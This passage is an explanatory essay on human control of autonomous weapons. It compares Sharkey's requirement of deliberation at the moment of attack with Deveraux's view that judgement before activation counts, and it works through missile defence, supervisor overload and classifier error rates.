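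The hardest case for Sharkey is an incoming missile, because a person who deliberates for 30 seconds may be dead before deciding. Sharkey has treated automatic defences against missiles and shells separately, as long as they only react to direct attacks and a person watches them and can shut them down quickly. This is sensible for a gun on a ship in open water, but it helps less at an air base, where friendly aircraft share the sky and the gun must first identify the object as a missile.

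### Deveraux: judgement before activation counts too

In January 2026, Deveraux proposed that people should exercise judgement throughout the process of using a weapon, including before they activate it. The supervisor's decision in the last seconds would then be only one of several human decisions.

This fits the way armies already use many weapons. An artillery crew cannot call back an ordinary shell, so the people who choose the target, the ammunition and the moment have to use all their judgement before it is fired. A planner with an hour has time to consult a lawyer, look at recent pictures of the valley and exclude the road to the school, but the supervisor who later has 13 seconds does not.

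A decision made before launch can become outdated, for example if a bus then enters the valley. Sharkey's requirement that somebody know the situation at the time of the attack is meant to guard against this. Spreading judgement across many people can also make each of them less careful, because the planner expects the supervisor to notice mistakes and the supervisor assumes the planner has already ruled them out.

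Deveraux's position is close to the American directive, which sets requirements for designers, testers, trainers and commanders as well as operators. It is also easier than Sharkey's to reconcile with Türkiye's reading of the Geneva text.

### When there are more alerts than seconds

Suppose eight alerts arrive together, each needs an answer within 60 seconds, and a proper check takes 25 seconds. The supervisor can check only two, and the positions differ on what should happen to the other six.

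Under Sharkey's standard, the weapons must hold fire because nobody has deliberated about these attacks. The standard therefore limits how many attacks each supervisor can oversee, while the directive sets no such limit. An army needs four supervisors to carry out all eight attacks, or it has to accept fewer attacks.

Under Deveraux's approach, the six weapons can fire within their assigned limits if people have exercised enough judgement beforehand. The shortage of time is then not in itself a violation, and there is no maximum number of systems. Planners are still responsible for a shortage they could have foreseen. If they know that one person can check only two of eight targets, they should approve the mission only if they would also accept the other six attacks without a supervisor.

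If the software labels 95% of targets correctly, the six unchecked alerts contain on average

$$6 \times 0.95 = 5.7$$

real targets and 0.3 mistakes. Holding fire spares the 0.3 and gives up the 5.7. For drones hunting trucks, this is often a reasonable price, because the army can attack most of the trucks later, while nobody can undo an attack on a bus. For a base under missile attack, holding fire could mean almost six missiles getting through.

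The average also doesn't show whether mistakes are spread out or clustered. If they are independent, most waves of six contain none and a few contain one. If all the weapons share the same faulty classification, 19 waves out of 20 contain no mistakes and the other contains six. A limit on the number of attacks before a person has to decide again would cut that wave short, but it could also stop a real defence halfway through. Planners can choose the limit only if they know which pattern to expect, and they can't learn that by testing one weapon at a time.
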